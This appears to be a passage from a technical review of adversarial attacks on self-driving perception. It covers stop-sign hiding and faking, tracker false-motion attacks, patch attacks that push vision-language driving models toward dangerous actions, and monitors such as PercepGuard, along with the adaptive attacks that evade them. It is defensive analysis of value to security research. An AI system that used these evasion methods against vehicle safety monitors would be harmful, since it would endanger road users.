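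However, successive moments in one approach are not independent, just as the frames a tracker compares are not. If all ten moments always had the same outcome, hiding and faking would each work 80% of the time. In a milder case, half of all approaches happen in light that suits the attack, with a success rate of 99% at each moment, and the other half happen in worse light, with a rate of 61%. The average is still 80%, but hiding now works in about 46% of approaches instead of 11%. Faking still works in more than 99.9%.

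Correlation thus helps the hiding attack a lot and hardly affects a strong faking attack, but it makes a weak faking attack less likely to succeed. A faking attack with a 10% chance of success at each moment works in 65% of approaches if the ten moments are independent, but in only 10% if they all have the same outcome.

If a hiding attack and a faking attack have the same success rate at each moment, the faking attack is at least as likely to succeed overall, however the moments are correlated. Hiding has to work at every moment, so its overall chance of success is at most its lowest chance at any single moment, while faking has to work only once, so its overall chance is at least the highest.

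The number of moments depends on speed. Wang and colleagues put it at

m = d / (v·t)

where d is the distance at which the detector can first find an unaltered sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time the software needs to store a detection. Their memory trials show that t is at most one second. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, roughly the distance from which the test runs began. With t at one second, the two patterns that fooled C2 may have had to hide the sign for some 20 moments in a row, three times over. An attack with an independent 80% chance at each moment would manage 22 in a row less than 1% of the time. These two patterns must have worked on C2's detector almost without interruption.

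The low speed also made the test unusually hard for the attacker. At 35 mph the car covers the same 50 metres in about 3.2 seconds, and by the same formula an attack with an 80% chance of succeeding at each moment would hide the sign in almost half of approaches. Some of the 28 combinations that failed on the roof might therefore work at ordinary road speeds.

### Published attacks, scored again

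Wang and colleagues used these formulas to rescore the published attacks. They printed the patterns, measured how often each one worked in 5-metre bands up to 30 metres, and calculated the chance of success over a whole approach. They averaged the results for speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and for values of t from 0.05 to 1 second. In the following results, the attacker has full knowledge of the detector:

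| Hiding attack | Average over distance bands | Score with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB on YOLO v3 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 and FTE lose most of their apparent effectiveness under the new score because each seldom works in one distance range. RP2 hid the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and FTE in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres. The new score multiplies the success rates for each range, so high rates elsewhere can't offset a low one as they could in an average. Distances at which the detector misses every clean sign don't raise the score either, because a 100% success rate only multiplies it by one.

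When the team tried the patterns on six public detectors they were not made for, the average hiding rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6% once the team included memory. The team sees the similarity to the 6.67% from the real cars as support for its explanation. This support is loose because one of the five functions on those cars had no memory, and the cars' closed detectors may have little in common with the six public ones.

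The exact scores are uncertain because t, the time needed to store a sign, is known only to be at most one second. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if t is one second, but about 2% if it is half a second. The formula also uses the share of frames in which an attack works as its chance of success for a whole moment, and treats the moments as independent. This can make a hiding attack look much weaker than it is, as the example with good and bad light shows.

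For a car that brakes by itself, the score has another weakness. It counts any detection before the car reaches the sign as a failed attack, even one that comes too late for the car to stop. SIB hid the sign in 99.2% of frames between 15 and 20 metres and in all frames beyond that. The detections that pull its score down to 45.1% nearly all come from closer than 15 metres, which is the distance a car needs to stop from 30 mph under hard braking. The dashboard would show the sign in time to count as a success for the car, and the car would still cross the line. (The SIB sign in the 2023 simulation did far worse at 15 to 20 metres, so results evidently vary a great deal between versions of one attack.)

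Memory strengthens faking attacks, the opposite of its effect on hiding attacks. With full knowledge of the detector, the hiding version of SIB averages 87.1% and the faking version 29.1%. With memory included, they score 45.1% and 87.6%, so the faking version becomes the stronger one. Memory also leaves little to gain from a better faking attack. One published refinement of RP2 raised the average from 67.6% to 82.8%, but the score with memory rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

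### What a false sign in memory can cause

In a press release from the researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025), Ningfei Wang said that the memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The release lists emergency braking and speeding among the possible results. The only attacks the team had tried on the four cars were ones that hide signs, so its claim that faking is easy was based on the formula and on the memory trials, in which C2 still displayed a stop sign a minute after the sign was gone.

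A more direct test came in November 2025 from a team that included two of the same researchers. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, two production cars displayed a false sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning of children crossing, in 97% of runs. The team drove each car away after every run to clear its memory, so that one success could not carry over into the next run. This test also recorded only what the car displayed.

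A single false detection can be enough to stop a car that acts on what it detects, but only if it comes early enough. In the same paper, earlier false stop signs never stopped the simulated car because the detector recognized them only at short range, about 15 metres in one case, which left too little time to react. A speed limit, however, takes effect when the car passes the sign, so a false one detected a few metres away can do as much harm as one detected from far off.

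Tesla's manual page *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* warns that the system may detect a stop sign incorrectly and slow the car unexpectedly. Briefly pressing the accelerator lets the car continue at a green light, but at a stop sign it has no effect until the car has stopped. A needless stop mainly endangers the traffic behind.

Map data could in principle expose a false sign, but it could not have influenced the results on the parking roof, because no map lists the researchers' temporary signs. Wang and colleagues also found no evidence in manuals or on official websites that the tested brands combine the camera with other sources for sign recognition. Tesla does use maps and GPS for stop signs, but according to its manual, even the latest maps lack some signs and the feature relies heavily on the cameras. An incomplete map can reveal a sign that the camera missed, but it is much less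 useful for rejecting a false one, because a sign missing from the map may be real.

Road tests in 2026 suggest that adding a map does not reliably remove even ordinary errors. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, of three cars with speed assistance, a technology that combines camera and GPS data. The worst car showed the wrong limit at about one in four places where the limit changed, and the best at about one in ten. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* identifies the worst as the MG ZS. According to Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, the hybrid version of that model combines map-based limits with camera readings.

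All three cars in the Thatcham tests sometimes displayed speed limits that do not exist in British law, such as 5 and 100 mph. Awan notes that such a reading can cause harsh braking or acceleration if the speed assistance controls the cruise control. Thatcham's engineers recommend filtering out limits that a country does not use. This would be a simple defense against absurd false signs, but it would let through a false 30 mph sign on a fast road. The tests involved no attacker, and the results do not separate camera errors from map errors.

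Software that inspects the image has not solved the problem either. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack* tested three defenses that search for suspicious patches, and the false signs still worked 83%, 58% and 44% of the time. The most effective defense also cut the detection of genuine signs to 4%, which makes it unusable on the road. Partial protection against false signs is even less useful when a car remembers a sign after detecting it once. If a false sign has a 44% chance of working at each of five independent moments, the chance that it works at least once is about 94%. Hiding attacks are easier to defend against, because the car only has to detect the real sign once.

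Wang and colleagues reported their results to the manufacturers of all four cars, but they mention no fix. A car could delete a stored sign when the camera has a clear view of its location and no longer detects it. This would limit the effect of a brief false detection, but it would also help a hiding attack that fails once early in the approach, because the sign would no longer stay in memory until the car had passed it.

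## False motion: camera errors that agree from frame to frame

The sign memory in production cars stores each sign's content and location. A tracker also stores each object's velocity, which lets it predict the object's position during a brief detection failure. But if a few false detections in a row shift the object's apparent position in the same direction, the tracker treats the shift as movement. It may then keep predicting movement in that direction after the detector has recovered.

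### A displaced car instead of a missing one

Jia and colleagues demonstrated a false-motion attack on a camera tracker in 2019. Under the recommended tracker settings, an attack that only hides a car needs about 60 consecutive frames. Theirs, which also reported the car slightly to one side, needed only two or three on average.

The difference comes from the way a tracker decides which detection belongs to which track. It predicts where the box around each object should be and looks for a detection that overlaps the prediction. A slightly displaced box still overlaps, so the tracker accepts it as the same car and corrects its estimates of both position and velocity. In a simplified form, with T as the time between frames and r as the residual, the velocity correction is

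new velocity = old velocity + G·r / T

where G is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the filter reacts. Suppose G is 0.1, the camera takes 30 frames a second and the false detection lies 0.3 metres to the left of the prediction. The track then gains a leftward velocity of 0.1 × 0.3 × 30 = 0.9 metres a second. If the next residual is 0.3 metres to the right, the two corrections cancel, which is how the filter gets rid of ordinary jitter. Three residuals of 0.3 metres to the left add up to 2.7 metres a second.

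When the attack stops, the detector again detects the car in its true position. If the track has drifted far enough, the new detection no longer overlaps the track. The tracker then treats the real car as a new object, which goes without a track for another 0.2 seconds. Meanwhile, the old track continues at its false velocity for up to two seconds.

Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 video clips, hand-picked from 100 random clips in a public driving dataset. In ten clips, they tried to make a parked car appear to move into the road, and in the other ten, to make a car ahead appear to move out of the way. With three attacked frames, displacing the object succeeded in nearly 100% of cases, while only hiding it succeeded in at most 25%. Hiding succeeded only when the camera car turned while the object was missing, so that the object reappeared away from its predicted place. Displacing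 the object in a single frame succeeded in 50% of cases under one filter setting and 30% under another.

The two tracker thresholds made little difference to the number of frames the attack needed, but they determine how long its consequences last. A long reserved age, which protects against hiding, makes the consequences worse here because the false track survives longer.

These results come from digitally altered recordings, so no vehicle reacted to the error. The attack counted as successful if the detection of the real car no longer matched any existing track. The two kinds of displacement would probably also differ in their consequences. A parked car that seems to pull out can appear to stay in the attacked vehicle's path for two seconds. A car ahead that seems to leave the lane lacks a track of its own for only 0.2 seconds after the attack ends. A following car at 30 mph travels 2.7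 metres in that time. A brief attack is therefore more likely to cause needless braking than a crash into the car ahead, unless the attacker can repeat or prolong it.

### A fixed pattern that seems to move

Some later attacks on trackers used patterns that changed during the attack, for example from a projector. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, published in May, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead put a fixed pattern on a vehicle's bodywork. As another car approaches, its camera views the pattern from a changing angle, and the detector's estimate of the vehicle's position drifts a little further in each frame. The tracker and the prediction software treat the drift as a vehicle cutting in, and the approaching car brakes or stops trying to overtake.

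The team ran three camera-based detectors on 220 scenarios from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They connected the detectors to two sets of tracking, prediction and planning software to see what the errors would do. They counted an attack as successful if the planner ordered braking of at least 3 m/s² within three frames.

| Test | Scenarios | Average shift in third frame | Hard braking |
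|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes not used to make the pattern | 120 | 0.52 m | 55.3% and 62.2% (two sets of software) |
| Scenes also used to make the pattern, ten groups | 100 | 0.89 m | 75.6% |
| Best of these ten groups (vans ahead on the right) | 8 | 0.93 m | 87.5% |

The highest rate, 87.5%, is thus seven successes in eight scenes, with a pattern made for those same scenes. The first row is a better guide to what would happen if a car met the patterned vehicle somewhere new. The threshold for "hard" braking is also low here, below even the 3.4 m/s² that was the gentler of the two braking strengths in the stop-sign simulations.

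Much of the effect arose after detection. On the unseen scenes, the average shift grew from 0.12 metres in the first frame to 0.29 in the second and 0.52 in the third. The prediction software projected this drift forward, which moved the patterned vehicle's predicted path by about 3 metres on average. In one scene, a vehicle that was about to turn right seemed to drift left, and the car behind abandoned its plan to overtake.

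Ju and colleagues argue that the drift has to grow steadily, and they tested a version of the pattern made without that requirement. Against one detector, it still moved the vehicle by 0.51 metres in the third frame, compared with 0.68 for the full version, but the rate of hard braking fell from 57.5% to 26.7% with one set of software and from 65.0% to 41.7% with the other. Another weakened version moved the vehicle less (0.43 metres), and its drift grew steadily in slightly fewer cases, yet it caused hard braking more often, in 46.7% and 48.3% of cases. Steady growth probably helps, but it isn't enough by itself to predict braking.

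The attack also depended heavily on knowing the detector. A pattern made for one detector shifted the vehicle's apparent position by at most 0.13 metres when used on another. The team added the patterns digitally to recorded images rather than painting them on a vehicle, and the recordings could not change in response to braking. The tested systems used only cameras, and the team had assembled the systems' software from separate research programs.

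Software built for actual driving may be less affected by the error. Zhang and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that Baidu's Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting where it will go. Apollo also relies on a learned predictor only when the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings; otherwise, it predicts mainly from lane information. If a car seems to drift half a metre within a marked lane, Apollo might therefore still predict that it will stay there.

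### Changed labels that break a track

An attacker may be able to disrupt tracking by changing an object's detected type instead of its position. Trackers often use both to match detections, since a car in one frame is unlikely to be a motorcycle in the next. Apollo and Autoware use different tracker settings for different types and penalise matches between detections and tracks of different types.

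Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the weakness on a nuScenes scene. They changed the label of a nearby vehicle from "car" to "motorcycle", and the tracker started a new track for the supposed motorcycle. After half a second, it discarded the car's track and its movement history. The new track covered less than half a second, too little for the prediction software to use, so the system had no forecast for a vehicle it could still detect.

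Half a second is a quarter of the two seconds that an attack by hiding would need under the recommended settings. The false label is also easier to produce than a precisely displaced box, because the attacker does not have to control where the detector places the object. But the demonstration covers one scene and one combination of software, and the team inserted the false labels directly. The consequences are milder than those of a missing object, because the car still detects an object and a planner that brakes for any obstacle in its path could still stop. The danger is greatest when a safe decision depends on where the other vehicle is going, as at a junction.

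### Detectors that combine several frames

Many newer detectors combine information from several frames to detect objects, instead of leaving the tracker to combine it. This makes them less sensitive to a single bad image, but it also means a false image can affect later detections.

*See No Evil* (2025) compares two trackers that follow objects described in words. In the tracker without a built-in memory, a single attacked frame lowered a standard score for tracking quality from 73 to 51. The tracker with a memory of eight frames resisted the first attacked frames much better, because the correct frames in memory outweighed the false ones. A larger memory made it more robust against an attack of two frames.

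This advantage shrinks as false frames fill the memory. In *ATLAS* (2026), a test of LiDAR detectors, those that combine several frames were consistently more vulnerable than those that use only one. When the attack removed objects, its success rate peaked once every frame in the history was false, then fell as correct frames replaced them. In the tests with phantom objects, however, one false current frame raised the success rate more than a history full of false frames followed by a correct one. Such a detector can therefore begin to recover as soon as the attack stops, whereas a tracker with a false velocity may continue in the wrong direction.

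Camera-based detectors show a similar pattern. *RESBev* (2026) reports that earlier frames help a detector cope with corrupted images, but that simply merging them with the current frame can carry the corruption forward. According to *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026), an attack has to suppress an object in both the earlier and current views, because earlier views can preserve evidence of the object after the current view has become misleading. The study used traffic cones inserted by computer into recorded drives.

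Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, used patterned clothing that hides pedestrians to test how much consistency between frames matters. Sparse4D-v3, a detector that combines frames, missed 36.0% of people even without an attack. Two earlier patterns left this rate almost unchanged at 36.2%, while a new pattern designed to work continuously raised it to 65.8%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the detector filters out flickering errors but not consistent ones. But in their own table, an older T-shirt pattern that was not designed to work continuously reached 64.6%, which weakens this explanation.

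Their results for separate trackers are more informative. They measured the longest run of frames in which the tracker lost the pedestrian:

| Tracker | No pattern | Earlier pattern (AdvReal) | Pattern designed for continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 10 | 39 | 74 |
| ByteTrack | 8 | 17 | 47 |
| QDTrack | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| SiamRPN++ | 6 | 6 | 8 |

DeepSORT and ByteTrack depend on a detector finding the person in each frame. For DeepSORT, the new pattern caused fewer breaks in the track than the earlier one (5.3 on average, compared with 22.4), but the longest gap was almost twice as long, at 74 frames, which exceeds even the recommended reserved age of 60. QDTrack also compares the appearance of objects across frames, and SiamRPN++ uses no detector and instead searches each new image for something that resembles the original target. Neither lost the pedestrian for much longer than usual.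 The experiment shows that the same run of detection errors can break one tracker and hardly affect another, but it used roadside camera views of pedestrians, so it doesn't show how a car would respond.

### Persistent errors in vision-language driving models

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in camera images and answers in words. It may describe the scene and recommend that the car brake, accelerate or turn. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three such models in the CARLA simulator. They placed one pattern on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing, meant to make the model recommend accelerating, and another on a motorway billboard, meant to make it recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier.

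The models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without an attack. The longest unbroken run of wrong answers averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 frames, depending on the model and the scene. The team sampled a frame every half second, so these runs lasted about three seconds or more. A safeguard that waits for three to five frames to agree before it acts would have accepted the wrong answer.

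The errors persisted because the pattern stayed in view and had much the same effect each time, not because the models carried them over from earlier frames. Omni-L, one of the three models, processes each frame separately, yet its wrong answers lasted more than six frames on average. This is a common-cause failure spread over time, in which successive frames are treated as independent evidence although the same pattern affects them all. LeapVAD, which draws on a bank of stored examples, had slightly longer runs of errors, and the team thinks the bank may be the reason.

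The attacks worked only when the car was between 5 and 30 metres away. In the crossing scene, the car approached at 30 km/h and would cover those 25 metres in three seconds, or about six samples. The errors thus lasted for nearly all of that range. Recovery at 5 metres comes too late, because a car at that speed needs nearly 6 metres to stop even with hard braking.

The motorway figures are less consistent. At 85 km/h, a car covers 25 metres in about one second, enough time for only two or three samples, but the reported runs average about seven. Either the billboard also worked from farther away or the samples were closer together, so the duration in that scene is uncertain. In both scenes, the team measured recommendations rather than collisions. A separate emergency brake might have overruled some of those recommendations.

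### False motion in a closed loop

The clearest closed-loop evidence on false motion comes from LiDAR rather than cameras. In collaborative perception, cars exchange processed sensor data so that each can see past obstacles. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies an attacker who joins such an exchange and sends false LiDAR data. The false data shift a real vehicle's apparent position by at most half a metre per frame. The receiving car processes this position as it would one from a camera, first with a tracker and then with prediction software.

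The team ran two kinds of test in CARLA, in which the victim reacted to what it perceived. In the first, the attack made a vehicle in the next lane appear to move towards the victim's lane. The victim braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs, and the attack cut its speed by an average of 11.7 km/h, or 52%, within a second. In the worst case, it slowed from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h.

In the second test, a stopped vehicle slightly blocked the lane and the attack shifted it out of the way. The victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs. The time left before a collision when it decided to brake fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. A late decision is not yet a crash, however. The time a car needs to stop before a stationary obstacle, expressed as time to collision at its current speed, is

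v / 2a

which is the stopping distance divided by the speed. At 22 km/h and with braking at 6 m/s², this is only about half a second, so a car with 1.4 seconds left could still stop. In the worst run, the victim was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left, and it could not. The researchers show one such case that ended in a collision.

In tests on recorded drives, shifts of up to half a metre per frame over three frames produced an error of about 1.4 metres in the track, which the prediction software turned into an average error of roughly 3 to 5 metres in the forecast path. The forecast brought the two vehicles within 3 metres of each other in 19% to 50% of cases in simulated recordings, but in only 7% to 11% of cases in recordings from real roads. The vehicles in the real recordings started farther apart, which probably explains part of the difference. This greater distance also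 makes the simulator's success rate of 9 in 12 a poor estimate of how often the attack would work in ordinary traffic.

Existing checks on shared data detected at most about 13% of the attacks on recorded drives, because a car displaced by half a metre still overlaps its true position. A new check that focuses on the data around each nearby vehicle detected between 49% and 84%, with false alarms in 5% of normal cases. It also detected the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs, including those where the victim drove normally.

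### Duration, direction and distance

How long an error has to last depends on the attacker's goal. To give a track a false velocity, it only has to last until the track has drifted away from the real object, which can take a tenth of a second. To delete a track, it has to last longer than the tracker keeps a track without a matching detection. Success in one frame is weak evidence that an attack can do either. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study of attacks on prediction software in which keeping the forecast wrong over six frames was much harder than making it wrong once.

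The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. Jia and colleagues needed fewer frames to move a parked car into the road than to move a car ahead out of it. Seen from a passing car, a parked car already seems to be moving away towards the roadside, so an error towards the middle of the road reverses its apparent motion. When the detector recovers, the car's true position is far from its track, and the tracker is less likely to reconnect the two. An error that exaggerates the existing motion leaves them closer together. A false lane change is also hard to detect, because a monitor that compares an object's motion with its label would have to allow cars to change lanes.

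The farther a car is from the victim's path, the more false velocity the attack needs. Suppose lanes are 3.5 metres wide and a car 1.8 metres wide drives in the middle of the lane next to the victim's. Its near side is 0.85 metres from the line between the lanes, so software that predicts two seconds ahead will forecast a crossing if the car seems to move sideways towards the victim at more than about 0.43 metres a second. In the example with the simplified filter, a single error of 0.3 metres gave the track twice that speed. A car one lane farther away would have to cover 4.35 metres, which takes 2.2 metres a second and, in the same example, three errors in the same direction.

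Making a real obstacle appear to move out of the way is harder than faking a cut-in. A false cut-in succeeds once the victim brakes, but a false departure has to last until the victim is too close to stop. At 22 km/h with hard braking, that point is only about 3 metres from the obstacle, and one correct forecast before then can still prevent the collision.

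## PercepGuard: checking whether an object moves like its label

Unlike false-motion attacks, which falsify an object's movement, misclassification attacks falsify its label. For example, the detector may find a car in the right place but label it a person, which could make a following car brake hard on a motorway. The object still moves like a car, so a monitor can check whether its movement matches its label. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) built such a monitor, PercepGuard, and described it in *That Person Moves Like A Car*.

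### A second label from the boxes alone

For each object, the vision system outputs a label and a track, which is a sequence of boxes. PercepGuard reduces each box to its height, its width and the horizontal and vertical position of its centre. It feeds these numbers into a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. The network never receives the image. It has learned from labelled driving videos how the boxes around cars, buses, trucks, bicycles and pedestrians usually change. After each new box, it outputs a probability for each class. Once the track is long enough, PercepGuard raises an alarm if the most probable class differs from the vision system's label.

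Suppose a car follows another at 30 mph (13.4 metres a second) with a gap of 30 metres, and a pattern on the leading car makes the detector label it a person. The detector's box around the leading car is wider than it is tall. While the gap stays constant, the box keeps its size and stays near the middle of the picture. A real pedestrian standing beside the road 30 metres ahead would have a narrow, upright box. One second later the pedestrian would be 16.6 metres away, so the box would be 1.8 times as tall and 1.8 times as far from the centre of the picture. The boxes around the leading car have neither this shape nor this movement, so the second network outputs "car", which contradicts the detector's "person".

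The network's accuracy levelled off after four or five frames, which Man and colleagues say take 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their recordings had only five frames a second, so five frames covered most of a second. Objects move much less in 0.17 seconds, so the tests do not show that such a short track would be enough.

On real recordings from American roads, PercepGuard raised a false alarm for about 5% of objects. The team then digitally added patterns that made the detector label cars as people. PercepGuard detected at least 99.6% of these attacks when the attacker did not know PercepGuard was in use.

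### An attacker who knows about the check

In a second round of tests, the attacker had full knowledge of both networks. The pattern now had to produce the label "person" and also boxes that the second network would classify as a person:

| Size of pattern, in an image of 416 × 416 pixels | Ordinary attacks detected | Adaptive attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| 40 × 40 | 100% | 90.3% |
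| 60 × 60 | 100% | 85.7% |

The largest pattern would cover the whole rear of most cars in the recordings. When the attacker could change more than half of the image (everything except the sky), detection fell to 42%.

PercepGuard was vulnerable because bounding boxes show movement only relative to the camera. A box that stays in the middle of the picture may belong to a car ahead travelling at the same speed, or to a person standing in front of a stopped car. To pass the car off as a person, the attacker only has to change the box from wide to upright, without altering its movement.

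*ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) had already demonstrated a similar weakness in a monitor that checks whether the objects in a single image belong together. Such a monitor would flag a speed-limit sign at a crossing, for example. In most tests, adaptive attacks fooled the detector more than 85% of the time and evaded the monitor more than 80% of the time. Both monitors compute their answer from the image the attacker has altered, so the attacker partly controls the evidence.

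### What the car's own speed adds

A measurement from another sensor can resolve the ambiguity. Along the road,

object's speed = car's own speed + relative speed

If the gap between a car travelling at 30 mph and the object ahead stays constant, the object is also travelling at 30 mph and can't be a pedestrian. To make the label "person" plausible, the attacker would have to make the object seem to approach at nearly 30 mph. The false box would then have to grow rapidly while still overlapping the car ahead, which carries the pattern. Otherwise, the attacker would also have to falsify the speed sensor, which according to Man and colleagues requires equipment within a few centimetres of the car.

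The team retrained the network with the car's own velocity and the relative velocity as extra inputs, using simulated drives. They then varied which sensors the adaptive attacker controlled:

| Sensors under attack | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and LiDAR (source of relative velocity) | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Camera, LiDAR and speed sensor | 72.7% |

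Controlling the LiDAR helped the attacker little, because the network can infer relative speed from how fast a bounding box grows or shrinks. It cannot infer the car's own speed this way, so measuring that speed adds more information.

The rise from 85.7% to 99.4% does not cleanly measure the benefit of the extra inputs, because the first figure comes from real recordings with five classes of object and the second from a simulator with three. The drop from 99.4% to 85.3% when the attacker also falsifies the speed sensor is better evidence, because both figures come from the same simulated data. With all three sensors under attack, detection was lower than the 85.7% PercepGuard achieved on real recordings without speed data, so extra inputs help only while the attacker can't tamper with them.

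Speed is also less useful for detecting a pedestrian falsely labeled as a car than a car falsely labeled as a person. An object moving at 30 mph is too fast to be a person, but one moving at walking pace could still be a car, because cars also crawl and stop. The check would have to rely mostly on the shape of the bounding box. The main tests by Man and colleagues involved vehicles mislabeled as "person" or, in some road tests, "stop sign", so they provide little evidence about pedestrians labeled as cars.

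PercepGuard had a similar limit in road tests. The team either mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a pickup truck or projected images onto the truck from the car behind. They drove through a parking garage and, at night, along a campus street. With speed data, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a normal speed for a pedestrian. A needless stop at that speed would do little harm.

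In the road tests, PercepGuard detected all the adaptive attacks, but the monitor could fit only the smallest of the three patterns, which seldom evaded detection in the digital tests either. Man and colleagues estimate that a monitor large enough for the biggest pattern could cost $40,000. People drove both vehicles and the team analysed the videos afterwards, so the tests do not show how a self-driving car would respond to an alarm.

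### A false alarm every few minutes

A 5% false-alarm rate sounds low, but a car meets many objects. If it meets n harmless objects and each has a probability p of causing a false alarm, then

expected number of false alarms = n·p

chance of no false alarm = (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 objects an hour and p = 0.05, the car would have 15 false alarms an hour. If the errors are independent, the chance of an hour without one is about one in five million. To limit false alarms to one every ten hours of driving, p would have to be about 0.03%, which is 150 times lower.

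City traffic can be much busier than this. The recordings used by Man and colleagues contain about 130,000 objects in 1,600 clips of 40 seconds, or about 7,300 objects an hour. A 5% false alarm rate would then produce a false alarm about every ten seconds. But the 5% comes from a selection of about 5,000 objects, and it may not hold for the many others that are far away or visible only briefly.

Since attacks are rare, nearly all alarms would be false. Suppose one object in 10,000 is under attack and the monitor detects 99% of attacks. Among a million objects, the monitor would raise 99 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 500 would be correct.

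The false-alarm rate could also be higher in use, because PercepGuard repeats its comparison with every new frame and a long track has many chances to produce a mismatch. When the team trained the network on simulated drives and tested it on real ones, false alarms rose to 17%. They also advise against using a network in the United Kingdom if it was trained on American roads, though they expect that some additional training would adapt it. Merging similar classes, such as cars and trucks, would help, and the distinction between them seldom matters for safety.

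PercepGuard raises too many false alarms for a car to brake hard at each one. Braking would also give the attacker the effect the false label was meant to cause. Ignoring the object would be worse, because the alarm concerns only its label and there is still something on the road. Man and colleagues therefore recommend sending the alarm to the planner as a warning, without an instruction to ignore the object.

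The planner could then treat the object's type as unknown and rely on its position and relative speed. If the gap to an object ahead is constant, the car does not need to brake hard. If the gap is shrinking fast, the car should brake whether the object is another car or a person. The label matters more for objects beside the road, since a pedestrian may step out where a parked car would stay put. The planner would have to allow for either possibility there, so it would sometimes slow down unnecessarily.

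### Hidden objects and altered signs

PercepGuard cannot check an object that the detector misses, because without boxes there is no track to test, so attacks that hide stop signs would not trigger it. It would also be of little use against an attack that changes a stop sign's label to "speed limit", since both signs stand still beside the road and produce similar tracks. A false lane change can also go undetected. PercepGuard does catch some fake objects, such as the pictures of stop signs on the back of the truck in the road tests, because real stop signs do not move along the road.

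*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), a later monitor by several of the same researchers, addresses hidden and displaced objects. It uses pose estimation software, which locates the parts of an object, such as a person's head and limbs or a vehicle's wheels and bumpers. VOGUES matches each set of parts to a track and raises an alarm if either has no match. If an attack removes a pedestrian from the detector's output, the pose software may still find the arms and legs. If the attack shifts the pedestrian's track to one side, the track and the body no longer match. Another network checks whether the parts move plausibly over time. VOGUES cannot detect a realistic fake, because a projected image of a person also has a head and limbs.

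VOGUES detected 99.5% of ordinary attacks in digital tests and 93.9% in physical ones. Its false-alarm rate in driving scenes was 1.78%. If that rate applies to each object, a car that meets 300 objects an hour would have about five false alarms an hour. Muller and colleagues report that an adaptive attack needs a visual disturbance about 50% stronger than an ordinary attack does. This makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out, and the pose software still depends on the same camera as the detector.

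Other monitors use more kinds of evidence and also try to correct the label. PhySense (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines an object's shape, texture and behaviour with its interactions with other objects. For example, a sign is more likely to be a stop sign if vehicles slow down at it, which could not be inferred from the sign's own track. PhySense detected and corrected over 99% of false labels. The team also tested it on the road with a Tesla Model 3, and running it shifted the car's path by less than 3 centimetres on average. Yu and colleagues concede that it is "not bulletproof" against adaptive attackers.

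In a later comparison, *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), PhySense corrected 86.5% of false labels, while the paper's own monitor corrected 92.1%. PhySense's drop from the original 99% suggests that these scores depend heavily on the choice of attacks and test data.

The 2026 monitor estimates the probability of each class twice, once from motion (p) and once from appearance (q), and calculates

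E = sum over all classes of (p − q)·ln(p / q)

An E above 0.2 triggers an alarm. Suppose the only classes are "person" and "car". If appearance gives 90% for "person" and motion gives 90% for "car", E is about 3.5. If both percentages are only 60%, E is about 0.16 and there is no alarm, although the most probable labels still differ. The basic form of PercepGuard would raise an alarm in both cases, so a graded score can avoid some false alarms about objects that are hard to classify.

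The designers chose the threshold to keep false alarms below 5%, but a vehicle that brakes sharply can briefly exceed it. When an object exceeds the threshold, the monitor replaces its visual label with one based on its motion. A false alarm can therefore replace a correct label with a wrong one, which is riskier than sending a warning to the planner. Against the most effective adaptive attack, the monitor corrected 72.4% of false labels.

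### Monitors for end-to-end driving

An end-to-end driving model may output no labels or tracks for a monitor to compare. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) therefore works directly with the camera images. Its monitor compares images from three cameras with overlapping fields of view, and compares each set of images with the previous one. It classifies the current images as normal or as showing one of three attacks: blur from sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, or digitally added ghost objects.

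In simulation, the monitor classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but only 1,780 of these were normal. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.17% would classify that many without an error about one time in twenty. The simulated cameras deliver 20 frames a second, or 72,000 an hour, so that rate would produce around 120 false alarms an hour. Sahu and colleagues trained and tested the monitor on the same three attacks. It may have learned to recognise blur and stripes instead of disagreement between views, in which case it could miss an unfamiliar attack. They did not test attackers who know about the monitor.

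They suggest that an alarm could trigger a safe halt or a switch to a backup controller. To avoid constant halts, a car could wait for several alarms in a row, but this would let intermittent attacks through. In their simulations, blurring only one frame in eleven cut one model's driving score from 100 to 36. Each result comes from a single route, and the other model sometimes scored higher under attack, so the exact scores mean little.

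### A consistent attack on target-following drones

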